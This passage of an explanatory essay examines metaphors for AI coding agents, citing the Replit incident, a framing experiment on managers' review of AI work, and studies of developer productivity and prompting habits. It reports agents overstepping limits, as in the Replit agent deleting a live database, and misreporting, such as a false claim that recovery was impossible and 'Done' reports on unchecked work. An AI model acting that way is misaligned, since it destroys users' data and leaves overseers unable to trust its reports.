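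The agent's confession was only partly reliable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the agent's statement about recovery was wrong, and anyone could have tested it in a few minutes. There is no evidence that the agent panicked. A person might well say "I panicked" after deleting a database, so a language model is likely to produce those words when someone demands an explanation for a deletion. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account.

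*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why asking an agent for its reasons is unreliable. The model produces the explanation in a new calculation that starts from the text of its earlier answer. That calculation may draw on whatever caused the answer, or it may only construct a plausible story. A reader can't tell from the transcript alone which happened.

A model's self-criticism is also a poor guide to whether it will repeat a mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then explained their guesses after seeing the right answer. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, many of them about stereotyping, but had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. This was a single, unusual task unrelated to code, but it shows that a model can describe a fault fluently without being any less prone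 to it.

People are not very good at explaining their own choices either. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, in which healthy people explained their choices with plausible reasons that had not influenced them. A junior's account of why they ran a command may be partly invented too. The contrast with an AI assistant is greater for simple facts. A junior who hadn't opened the backup page would usually know that they hadn't, and would have good reason not to tell their boss that all the backups were gone.

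### Does it bear responsibility?

A junior engineer who deletes a live database will probably remember it for the rest of their career. They may lose their colleagues' trust or even their job, and that risk makes people careful. An agent has no job to lose, and its apology doesn't commit anyone to doing things differently.

After the Replit deletion, the people and company behind the agent had to respond. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began to separate test databases from the ones customers depend on, so that an agent working on a test database could not delete a customer-facing one.

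In this respect the comparison with a junior holds up fairly well. If a new hire deleted the customer database in their first week, a sensible manager would ask why a new hire could do that, and the remedy would be the one Replit chose. A person's promise to be more careful might be worth something, but the comparison becomes dangerous when a programmer accepts that promise from an agent instead of restricting its access.

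### Would another description work better?

Critics of the comparison have proposed several replacements. Loy's *The AI coding trap* keeps the comparison but adds two exceptions, describing agents as "lightning fast" junior engineers that write code much more quickly than people and have no true capacity to learn. Like Hashimoto, Loy values the comparison as a reminder of good practices such as code review, tests and modular design, which remain useful even though agents have become more capable since Loy wrote. But the two exceptions are not enough, because neither would lead anyone to expect an agent to leave a file unread or make a false report.

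Grimm's amnesiac spy and McCue's "extremely capable contractor with amnesia" capture the mix of high skill and poor memory better than the junior engineer does. McCue's version clearly implies that programmers should write a complete brief every time, hand over self-contained tasks, and review the work just as carefully after several jobs have gone well. It now exaggerates the amnesia, because saved notes carry facts between sessions. It also creates a new false expectation, that the assistant will know whether it tested the final version, as a capable human contractor normally would.

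Others think any comparison with a person is a mistake. *Management is the wrong analogy for LLM augmentation* argues that good managers help people grow, but an agent has no career to develop. Programmers also reword prompts until the agent solves the problem their way, and write rule files full of capital letters, which would be an awful way to treat an employee. The essay recommends thinking of the agent as a text editor with a chat-like interface or a build script whose results vary. If people must have a human analogy, it suggests an outsourcing agency with a written statement of work, but adds that, unlike an agent, an agency would learn and show initiative.

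Kix, in *We should stop pretending like LLMs are software engineers*, also wants programmers to treat these products purely as tools, like the code completion that came before them. Kix complains that agents stray from their instruction files and write code that works but doesn't fit the rest of the project, and recommends using them for precise edits to a few files. This avoids most of the failures above, but it rules out the larger jobs that agents can now often finish.

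Thinking of an agent as "just a tool" also gives programmers wrong expectations. If a programmer leaves out something a compiler needs, the compiler stops with an error message, whereas an agent may fill the gap with a guess. Programmers rightly trust a build tool's "build succeeded" message because a fixed procedure has checked the result, but an agent's "Done" can look the same without that guarantee. Explaining the reason for a rule also doesn't make an ordinary tool work better, but Anthropic advises people to do this with Claude.

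Calling an agent a tool doesn't stop people from believing what it says. Lemkin wrote in his posts about the deletion, "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool", but he had still believed the agent when it said the data was gone.

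## Does calling the tool a colleague change how people check its work?

Programmers who compare a coding agent to a junior engineer usually mean it as a reason to check the agent's work. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, suspects that calling the agent a colleague can have the opposite effect. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says that when you find a mistake in a spreadsheet, you think you made it, but if you start calling the spreadsheet Steve, you might eventually believe that Steve did.

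In January 2026, Wiles and researchers from the consultancy BCG tested this idea on managers in human resources and finance. No programmers took part, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about code review. But unlike programmers' own accounts of the junior-engineer comparison, it included a group that reviewed the same work under a different description.

### The ALEX-3 experiment

For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. About a week later, 857 of them returned for an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

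Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budget documents. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three introductions. The first said the manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents. The second credited the drafts to "ALEX-3, your AI employee", and the third to Alex, a human employee. In the second and third introductions, the employee had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The documents were identical in all three.

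The main measure of checking was F1, a score that combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of errors caught. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which contain an error. The manager's precision is 7 out of 10, or 0.70, and their recall is 7 out of 20, or 0.35. F1 is twice the product of these two numbers divided by their sum, which here is 0.47. Flagging everything doesn't produce a high score, because a manager who flagged 100 passages and caught all 20 errors would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.20, and an F1 of 0.33. The managers' actual scores were close to the first example, with those given the AI tool introduction averaging 0.48.

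The table shows how each result changed when the introduction described an AI employee instead of an AI tool.

| Measure | All managers | Firms without AI agents on the chart | Firms with AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 (from 0.44) |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | +3 points | −3 points | +22 points (from 50%) |
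| Responsibility assigned to themselves, out of 100 | −2 | +1 | −9 (from 51) |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system, out of 100 | +3 | +2 | +8 (from 19) |

None of the changes for managers as a whole is statistically significant, but the accuracy estimate is precise enough to make an average fall of more than about 0.04 unlikely. For most managers, calling the AI an employee made little or no difference to how well they checked its work.

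The exception was managers whose firms already list AI agents on their org charts. Their recall fell from 0.37 to about 0.30, meaning they caught roughly six of every 20 errors instead of seven. They were also much more likely to ask for another reviewer, and they held themselves less responsible for the documents and the AI more responsible.

Attributing the drafts to Alex, the human employee, did not have these effects. If anything, managers at these firms caught slightly more errors and asked for less help when they believed a person had written the drafts, though these estimates are rough. So the problem is not simply that people check delegated work less.

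Wiles and colleagues think the word "employee" leads managers to treat the work as somebody else's, although an AI agent can't answer for it as a person could. One manager they interviewed said nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, but still felt an error was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, another manager's organisation has an agent called Kevin, and when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

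### Is asking for a second reviewer a way of avoiding work?

When there was no penalty for requesting a second review, 98% of managers in the comparison group wanted one. The researchers therefore asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested another reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Only 45% of the comparison group then requested one.

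*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a commentary on the research (Heil, 2026), reports that a later version of the paper calls the rise in requests a "hot potato" effect. On this reading, managers with an AI employee pass the work along so that they won't be holding it when an error comes to light. Wiles told HCAMag that these managers don't necessarily think the work is good and are "just kind of kicking it down the road".

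Managers may have asked for another reviewer because they knew they had checked badly. They caught only about 40% of the errors on average, so asking for help was often the choice that earned the reward. At firms with AI agents on their organization charts, describing the AI as an employee also made managers' choices match their own performance more often, by about 17 percentage points. Many of those who asked for another reviewer had checked badly and needed one, but they may have been avoiding the work and been right by accident.

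The firm then pays for two reviews, and whether the errors are caught depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment didn't include. The final document may be better than if the first manager had signed it off alone, provided the second reviewer checks carefully, or worse if they assume the first has already done most of the checking.

### How strong is the evidence?

The subgroup result is plausible, but there are several reasons to hold it loosely.

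The subgroup of managers at firms with AI agents on their charts is small. If it made up the same 23% of the final 813 managers, it contained fewer than 200 people, or about 60 for each introduction. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of firm was 0.084, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.16. The evidence for a rise in requests for another reviewer is much stronger. The evidence for shifts in responsibility is weaker, and those shifts are not significant at the usual 5% level when compared with the changes at other firms.

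The timing of a subgroup choice also matters, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one by chance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), the public part of the registration, lists the three descriptions and the outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, but Heil notes that the organisation-chart comparison was not the main subgroup comparison the researchers had registered in advance. Their reason for making it is that "AI employee" may sound like empty talk to a manager whose firm has never treated AI that way. They also checked whether daily AI use, working in technology or firm size produced the same pattern, and none did.

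Firms choose whether to put agents on their org charts, and those that do differ from the others in many ways. In the survey, for example, their managers were less senior and more enthusiastic about AI. So although the experiment can show that the description affected managers at these firms, it can't show that adding an agent to the chart would make managers elsewhere check less carefully.

The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". In the AI tool version, managers read that they had used the tool themselves and had started doing so recently. ALEX-3 had a name, had been on the team for six months and had drafted the documents itself. A manager might relax because the AI seemed familiar, or because someone else appeared to have done the drafting. Six months on the team can't be the whole explanation, since the human Alex had served just as long, but the experiment doesn't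 separate the effects of the name, the job and the place on the chart. About a quarter of the managers with the AI tool introduction later answered incorrectly when asked who had written the documents, which probably made the average effect look smaller.

Most of the figures here come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026. The later version that Heil describes has nearly identical results, with the number of errors detected falling by 17% rather than 16%.

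Three-quarters of the managers showed no sign of becoming careless when the name changed, but many readers will have seen accounts that leave this out. A reader who saw only those accounts would conclude that the change affects anybody. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* for MIT Technology Review, reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, and doesn't mention that this applies only to the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of the researchers' Harvard Business Review article, also gives the 18% as a finding about managers in general. Even Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, in their own short summary for BCG's research institute, write that "humanizing AI" can reduce review quality, without saying for whom. Krass and HCAMag both report that the finding is limited to the subgroup.

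Firms often give AI agents human names and jobs, hoping that staff will accept them more readily. In the experiment, describing the AI as an employee did not increase managers' wish to adopt AI or to spend time learning it, although both were already around 90% and had little room to rise. It did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee. If that is all a firm gains, even a small risk of worse checking is hard to justify.

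### What happens when programmers do the checking?

The effect could be smaller when people review code than when they review a budget, because a programmer can run the program and its tests, which will expose some errors however the programmer thinks of the agent. But it could also be larger, because an agent can produce far more code than anyone wants to read, which gives a programmer more reason to find an excuse not to read it.

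The experiment also didn't test the word "junior". It described ALEX-3 as an employee with six months in the job, and nothing in the description suggested that its work would be poor. Someone who thinks of a coding agent as a beginner may well check its work more than someone who thinks of it as a tool. On the other hand, teams that assign issues to a named agent list it alongside their human colleagues, which is similar to putting it on an organisation chart. If the subgroup result is real, these teams are the most likely to see it.

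Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence from programming in *From Preventive to Reactive*. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work on a coding task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Participants chose between adding a feature, setting up a new project and fixing a bug. None of the task descriptions mentioned security, so the researchers could see whether the engineers would raise it themselves.

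In the interviews, many engineers described AI as a junior colleague. One treated it as a colleague who is "slightly a junior engineer" and said, "I trust him, but not 100%". The engineer reads the AI's code and checks how the parts call each other before testing it on his own machine. Engineers who thought of AI this way were more likely to describe careful review and less likely to say they accepted suggestions wholesale, as defenders of the comparison would hope.

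In the coding sessions, however, engineers who had just called the AI a junior colleague did not consistently ask it for secure code. Only two of the 14 caught a security flaw that the task hadn't mentioned. One was adding a feature that let users edit their profiles, and saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change somebody else's profile by sending a different user number. The other fixed a bug and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI pointed out a risk of attacks that overload a server with traffic, which he admitted he hadn't thought of. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

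Bappy and colleagues give two different counts of the participants who left security out of their first prompts. In one passage they write that all 14 did, and in another that 12 did. Either way, at least 12 people who had just discussed security in an interview began a coding task without asking for it.

We can't tell whether the comparison caused this, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to think of the AI as a colleague or as a tool. The sample was also tiny, and the stakes were low. One participant was satisfied with the AI's output in the session but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind current models, and newer ones may handle more of these problems unprompted.

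The study does show that what engineers say about their reviewing is poor evidence of how they review, which weakens their case for the junior-engineer comparison. It also suggests that the comparison has a limit even for people who take it seriously, since a programmer can distrust the agent, read every line of its code, and still miss a flaw they weren't looking for. Asking about remaining concerns, as the second engineer did, revealed more than general wariness did, and it would work just as well for someone who thinks of the agent as a tool. Experience didn't help much either. The two engineers who caught flaws had entered the profession at different times, and those who missed them came from every group.

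Larger data from software firms suggests that programmers do check agents' work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, comparing firms that had adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The data doesn't record what the teams called their agents, so it can't settle whether the label matters. It does show why a "hot potato" effect would be harmful in software, where review is already the bottleneck and every change that one programmer passes on half-checked takes up another programmer's time.

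### Does it matter which kind of person?

A designer could also compare an AI tool to someone other than an employee. In 2020, before ChatGPT, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of such comparisons in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 260 participants each talked to what they believed was an AI agent. The researchers described the agent differently to different participants. Some descriptions suggested low competence, such as a toddler, and others high competence, such as a trained professional. Hidden human operators wrote the agent's replies without knowing which description the participant had been given.

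Participants gave higher ratings to agents described as less competent, although the operators performed at a human level in every case. This is probably because people who expected little were pleasantly surprised, while people who expected an expert noticed every shortfall. In another of their studies, however, people were more drawn to *trying* a system when its description suggested competence. A company therefore has a reason to describe its system as an expert to attract customers, but as a beginner to keep them.

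Participants only gave ratings and did not have to find errors. The ratings show that a person-like description can change how people judge identical behaviour, and that the direction of the change depends on the person described. When reviewing code, a programmer who expects a junior's work may look harder for mistakes, or may be so impressed by better code that they stop looking.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, as The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. In computer security, an insider is someone with legitimate access to a company's systems. This comparison should make people more cautious. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model during a task.

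Comparing the tool to an insider risk also treats it as a person, but it leads to different precautions than comparing it to a colleague. When a junior engineer makes a mistake, the natural response is to explain it and review their next piece of work. With an insider risk, a company decides beforehand what the person can reach and how to cut off their access, because review may not catch the damage in time. This is the better model for an agent with access to a live database. It is less useful for ordinary work because it doesn't help programmers write a clear request or judge a design. It is unclear whether it makes anyone more careful in practice.

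Other advisers use the employee comparison to add controls. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while humans remain responsible for oversight. Fuller differs from Wiles and her co-authors mainly over the word "employee". He wants the parts of employment that make people supervise, while Wiles's experiment suggests that at some firms people also hand over responsibility when an agent is called an employee. A team could get most of what Fuller recommends at little risk by writing down an agent's role and limits without giving it a name or a place on the organization chart.

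### One named person for each agent

The researchers' own remedy is to make one human responsible for each agent's work. "Every agent is owned by a person," Wiles told HCAMag, and that person answers for anything the agent does wrong. Her co-author Matthew Kropp told Fortune that there "can't actually be accountability" for an AI, so some human has to be responsible for the process. Wiles and colleagues also propose minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions and rules that stop people from asking for a second reviewer instead of checking the work themselves.

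The experiment did not test this remedy, so the evidence for it is indirect. The paper cites a 1999 review by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock, in which people put more effort into scrutinising their decisions when they expected others to judge those decisions. Managers in the subgroup also took more responsibility and caught more errors when they believed they had used a tool, which fits the idea that responsibility improves checking. But the researchers measured both responsibility and error-catching after changing the description, so one may not have caused the other.

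The experiment itself also gives reason for doubt. The managers who read about ALEX-3 knew that it reported to them, and their task was to review its work and sign it off. Managers at firms with AI agents on their organization charts still assigned themselves about 42 of the 100 points of responsibility, more than they gave the AI. Checking got worse even though each agent had a named human supervisor on paper. Ownership probably helps only if the owner expects real consequences, or at least questions, when an error gets through.

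Some industries already make a specific person accountable for AI. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that, under Britain's rules for senior managers in financial services, the manager responsible for retail lending decisions is also accountable for any AI used to make them. Regulators can investigate and penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the AI. This gives the manager a strong reason to pay attention, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors. Elsewhere, it is often unclear who is accountable. BSI, the British standards body, sees limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for their AI.

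Accountability can also "survive on paper while losing much of its content" if a system's role changes and nobody notices (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). A programmer might agree to own an agent that updates documentation, then find a few months later that colleagues have been using it to change the payment code. The programmer is still listed as the agent's owner but never decided whether it should do that job.

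Software teams have an advantage here because they already record who approves each change. But an approval only shows that someone clicked the button, and a programmer running five agents at once can own five pull requests without having read any of them. A useful rule would be for the person who gave the agent the task to read the change and run its tests before asking anyone else to review it, so that the second reviewer checks work somebody has already taken responsibility for.

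## How do programmers learn what to expect from a model?

Thinking of an agent as a junior engineer gives a programmer an initial idea of what to expect, but the programmer still doesn't know whether that agent can handle a database migration or whether it does better with long prompts than short ones. Programmers learn these things by using the agent, and many develop private rules about which jobs to hand over, which to keep and how to word a request. Some of these rules are wrong but can seem as well tested as the correct ones.

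### How a private rule forms

One developer put ChatGPT's success rate at 80% in English and 50% in Slovak. Such a belief might start when a developer asks in Slovak for a function that reads dates and gets code that doesn't run, then asks again in English and gets code that does. The developer would probably conclude that the language made the difference, although the second request may also have been clearer, and the same Slovak prompt might have worked on another try because the output is partly random. If the developer writes only in English from then on, they never find out how often Slovak would have worked.

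Developers almost never test their rules about what to avoid, but they do at least some testing of their rules about what to use, because the failures turn up in their own work.

This rule may well be right about which language works better. *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, by Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell, cites a study in which GitHub Copilot did significantly worse with prompts in Chinese than in English. The percentages are harder to believe. If ChatGPT succeeded 65% of the time in both languages, a developer who tried ten tasks in each would still see a gap of three or more successes (eight against five, say) about a quarter of the time. Telling a true 80% from a true 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 40 tasks in each language, all of similar difficulty, and hardly anyone keeps that sort of record.

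One participant in *The Programmer's Assistant* (2023), an early study of a coding chatbot, concluded that "you need to ask many times if you want to get an answer", although the chatbot gave a correct and complete response 80.2% of the time. It gave a wrong answer 9.6% of the time, and most of the other responses were incomplete or showed that it hadn't understood the question.

Luck alone could give people very different impressions of the same chatbot. If every request had a one-in-five chance of failing, after five requests about a third of users would have seen no failures and about a quarter would have seen two or more. The first group would probably call the chatbot reliable, and the second might well start making every request twice.

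If a model failed purely at random one time in five, a second attempt would succeed four times out of five whatever the user changed. Someone who added "think carefully" to the second attempt would usually get a better answer and might credit the phrase. Real failures are only partly random, since a model that can't do a task will keep failing at it, but they are random enough to make a useless phrase look effective.

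### From one task to another

Programmers also have to guess whether a model can do tasks they haven't tried it on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model succeed or fail on one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. A programmer who watches a model write a correct database query might become more confident that it can design the database, but no more confident that it can choose a colour scheme.

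An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same tasks and counts the correct answers. In daily use, people choose tasks based on what they believe about the model. A model can therefore be at least as good as another at every task and still succeed less often in daily use.

For example, a programmer has 30 tasks to do and two models to choose from:

| Tasks | Model A gets right | Model B gets right |
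|---|---|---|
| 10 unit tests | 10 | 10 |
| 10 file parsers | 0 | 10 |
| 10 time-zone fixes | 0 | 0 |

A programmer sees Model A fail to write a parser, so she gives it only the ten unit tests, and it gets them all right. She then sees Model B write a good parser. A time-zone fix looks easier to her than a parser, so she gives Model B all 30 tasks, and it gets 20 right. Model B's success rate in use is 67%, compared with 100% for Model A.

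Model B has also done twice as much useful work, so whether she is worse off with it depends on how much time she loses to each mistake. If each correct result saves her one hour and each mistake loses her *c* hours, Model A saves her 10 hours and Model B saves her 20 − 10*c*. If she loses half an hour per mistake, Model B is the better choice and saves her 15 hours. If she loses three hours per mistake, because the error reaches customers before anyone notices, using Model B loses her 10 hours overall. If she had known that Model B has trouble with time zones, she would have done those tasks herself and saved 20 hours in either case.

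She can use the same arithmetic to work out how confident she should be before handing over a task. If the chance of success is *p* and a mistake loses her *c* hours, she can expect to gain *p* hours and lose (1 − *p*)*c*, so handing it over is worthwhile when *p* is at least *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when a mistake loses her one hour, 75% when it loses her three, and 99% when it loses her 99. Vafa and colleagues use it to represent how much is at stake.

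One study of how people generalise from a model's answers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks from two benchmarks. The tasks range from school subjects and law to logic puzzles.

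Most randomly drawn pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. When people did generalise, they did so fairly consistently. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change someone's mind. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. Failures were more likely than successes to change a belief, with predicted chances of 46% and 32%. If programmers react in the same way, one early failure could discourage them from using an assistant for a whole category of work.

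Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models, using BERT's predictions in place of real people's beliefs. When the penalty for a mistake was no larger than the reward for a correct answer, GPT-4's performance matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. At the 99% threshold, it had the lowest score of the eight, 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. They also found real participants making this kind of error about another large model, Llama-2 70B. After it correctly tracked which soccer players had swapped positions, participants became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed to solve that one.

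GPT-4's last place is weak evidence that it was worse than the other models. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much the simulated people doubted a model's wrong answers. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people gave each model's wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. GPT-4 answered far more questions correctly than the small models, but its users would have been no better at predicting where it would fail.

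The models in this test are now outdated, and current ones would answer most of the same questions correctly. The argument still applies to any model whose failures are hard to foresee, and coding agents still have such failures, such as reporting on files they never opened. Programmers may not generalise like the people on Prolific, because those participants saw one answer from a model they knew nothing about, while a programmer may see hundreds in a week. Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they get to know language models better.

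### Habits that settle within five sessions

There is some evidence that long use changes people's habits less than one might expect. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 139,535 sessions from 7,955 people who used a public chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the task in each session's first message from the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program that sorts these names", the program is the task and "Please" is part of the wording. They converted the wording into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts are similar, and counted a wording as new if its vector was far enough from those of everything the same person had written before.

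People kept bringing new kinds of task, at a steady rate of about two every three sessions. But within about five sessions, the average regular user had settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests, and rarely added another. One user began with "Please" and "i need", switched to bare instructions by the fourth session, and then added "simple words only" to three requests in a row, including one for a story and one for an explanation of an article.

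Users' prompts differed in wording as much after many sessions as at the start. If practice were teaching everyone what works best, the prompts should have grown more alike. Perhaps many styles work equally well. If so, programmers who are convinced that one way of prompting is best are probably describing their own history with the tool more than the model.

People were also much more likely to use a phrase in later sessions if they had used it in their first five. Those who had written "please" early used it in 29% of their later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For "act", as in "act as a lawyer", the figures were 17% and 0.4%. Across 13 such words and phrases, people who used one early were between 5.7 and 49.4 times more likely to use it later. For an arbitrary letter of the alphabet, the ratio was only about two.

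This doesn't show that the early sessions caused the later habits. Someone who says "please" to everybody will say it to a chatbot in the first week and in the tenth. Zhu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between users, and the association remained strong. But each person has only one set of first sessions, so it is hard to separate a habit they formed then from one they already had. The researchers say their data can't support causal claims. People who varied their wording more at the start also kept using the chatbot for longer, though keen users would probably do both anyway.

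The logs also don't show what people believed when they typed their prompts. A programmer may start every prompt with "act as a senior engineer" because they think it improves the code, or just out of habit. People also used the chatbot for many things besides coding. They worded their coding requests somewhat differently, but the study didn't measure how quickly programming habits in particular settle. Programmers might keep adapting for longer than other users, since code that doesn't run is a clearer sign of failure than a dull poem.

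People's prompting habits can change again when they try a new model. The chatbot originally used GPT-3.5 and added GPT-4 as a second option in October 2023. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had more than three sessions with each. Their last few prompts to GPT-3.5 were nearly identical in wording, but their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from these about as much as a beginner's early prompts differ from one another, so they seem to have started experimenting again. However, these people chose to try GPT-4, and they may have been unusually curious or had harder tasks in mind. The study also doesn't show whether their new wording worked better.

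### Why experience is a poor teacher

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people stop exploring so early partly because a chatbot gives a plausible reply to almost anything. A user who gets an okay answer from a mediocre prompt has no sign that a better prompt exists. A programmer who types "fix the login bug" and gets a clumsy patch that works will probably type something similar next time.

Programmers also can't easily tell which part of a prompt mattered. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which rewording a request without changing its meaning led Copilot to produce different code in about 46% of cases. Different code isn't necessarily worse, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. But if any rewording can change the result, a programmer who adds a favourite phrase and gets better code can't tell whether the phrase helped or whether another change would have worked as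 well.

Programmers often discover a model's errors too late to learn much from them. According to research reviewed by Lee and colleagues, people often accept Copilot's suggestions and put off checking them. If a bug surfaces three weeks later, the programmer has already counted the prompt as a success and may not remember which prompt it was, particularly if somebody else finds the bug.

Using AI can also create problems for other people. Chen and Stratton found that AI made individual coding work more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to firms' output. With agents, this was because reviews slowed down. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes similar data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull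 request had all grown several times faster than those gains. These data can't establish that AI caused all of the extra bugs, but a programmer who judges an agent by how quickly they can open a pull request won't see most of these problems.

Even a programmer who checks the assistant's answer straight away may judge it by a biased standard, because seeing the answer can change what they were looking for. Lee and colleagues asked 12 computer science students to name parts of a program, sometimes with Copilot's suggestions on screen and sometimes without. In one example from the paper, all eight students who could see suggestions chose the name `DataSource`, while the four who couldn't chose four different names. Across the experiment, names were significantly more predictable when suggestions were visible, even if students had to type them by hand. The sample is small and naming is a minor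 part of programming, but the result gives programmers some reason to doubt the feeling that the assistant wrote exactly what they had in mind.

### Misjudging the time saved

The clearest evidence that programmers misread their own experience comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done either with any AI tools the developer chose or with none. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

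The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 48. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Each developer completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, on code they knew extremely well, and noted how long each one took. Afterward, their estimate had changed by only four percentage points and was still 39 points off. One reason is that nobody does the same task both ways. A developer who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI can't tell that it would have taken an hour by hand. They may also have mistaken less effort for less time, since several studies in Lee and colleagues' review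 found that Copilot makes work feel less mentally demanding.

The slowdown itself is out of date, and it came from an unusual setting, with large, mature projects and developers who had little to gain from help in finding their way around. Less than half of them had used Cursor before. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

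| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the original group went from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, although the review *Vibe Coding* describes it as "essentially unchanged". Both of the newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't prove that AI saved time. METR thinks it did, and that the trial understates how much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably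 made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

That developer may have been right about the 20 hours. But people held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial couldn't test their strongest beliefs about it. Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while the agent ran and weren't sure how many minutes to record.

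One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures progress between two models, not the total time AI saves. The result suggests that even an accurate sense of what AI can do for a programmer can quickly become outdated.

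Programmers' own estimates have risen as well. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected this gap because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and accurately report a very large gain in speed, even if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

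The median respondent, looking back to March 2025, put their gain in value at 1.3 times. The first trial, under way at the time, found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. Both results could be right, because the two groups did different work and value isn't the same as time. Some of the highest estimates look wrong, however. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

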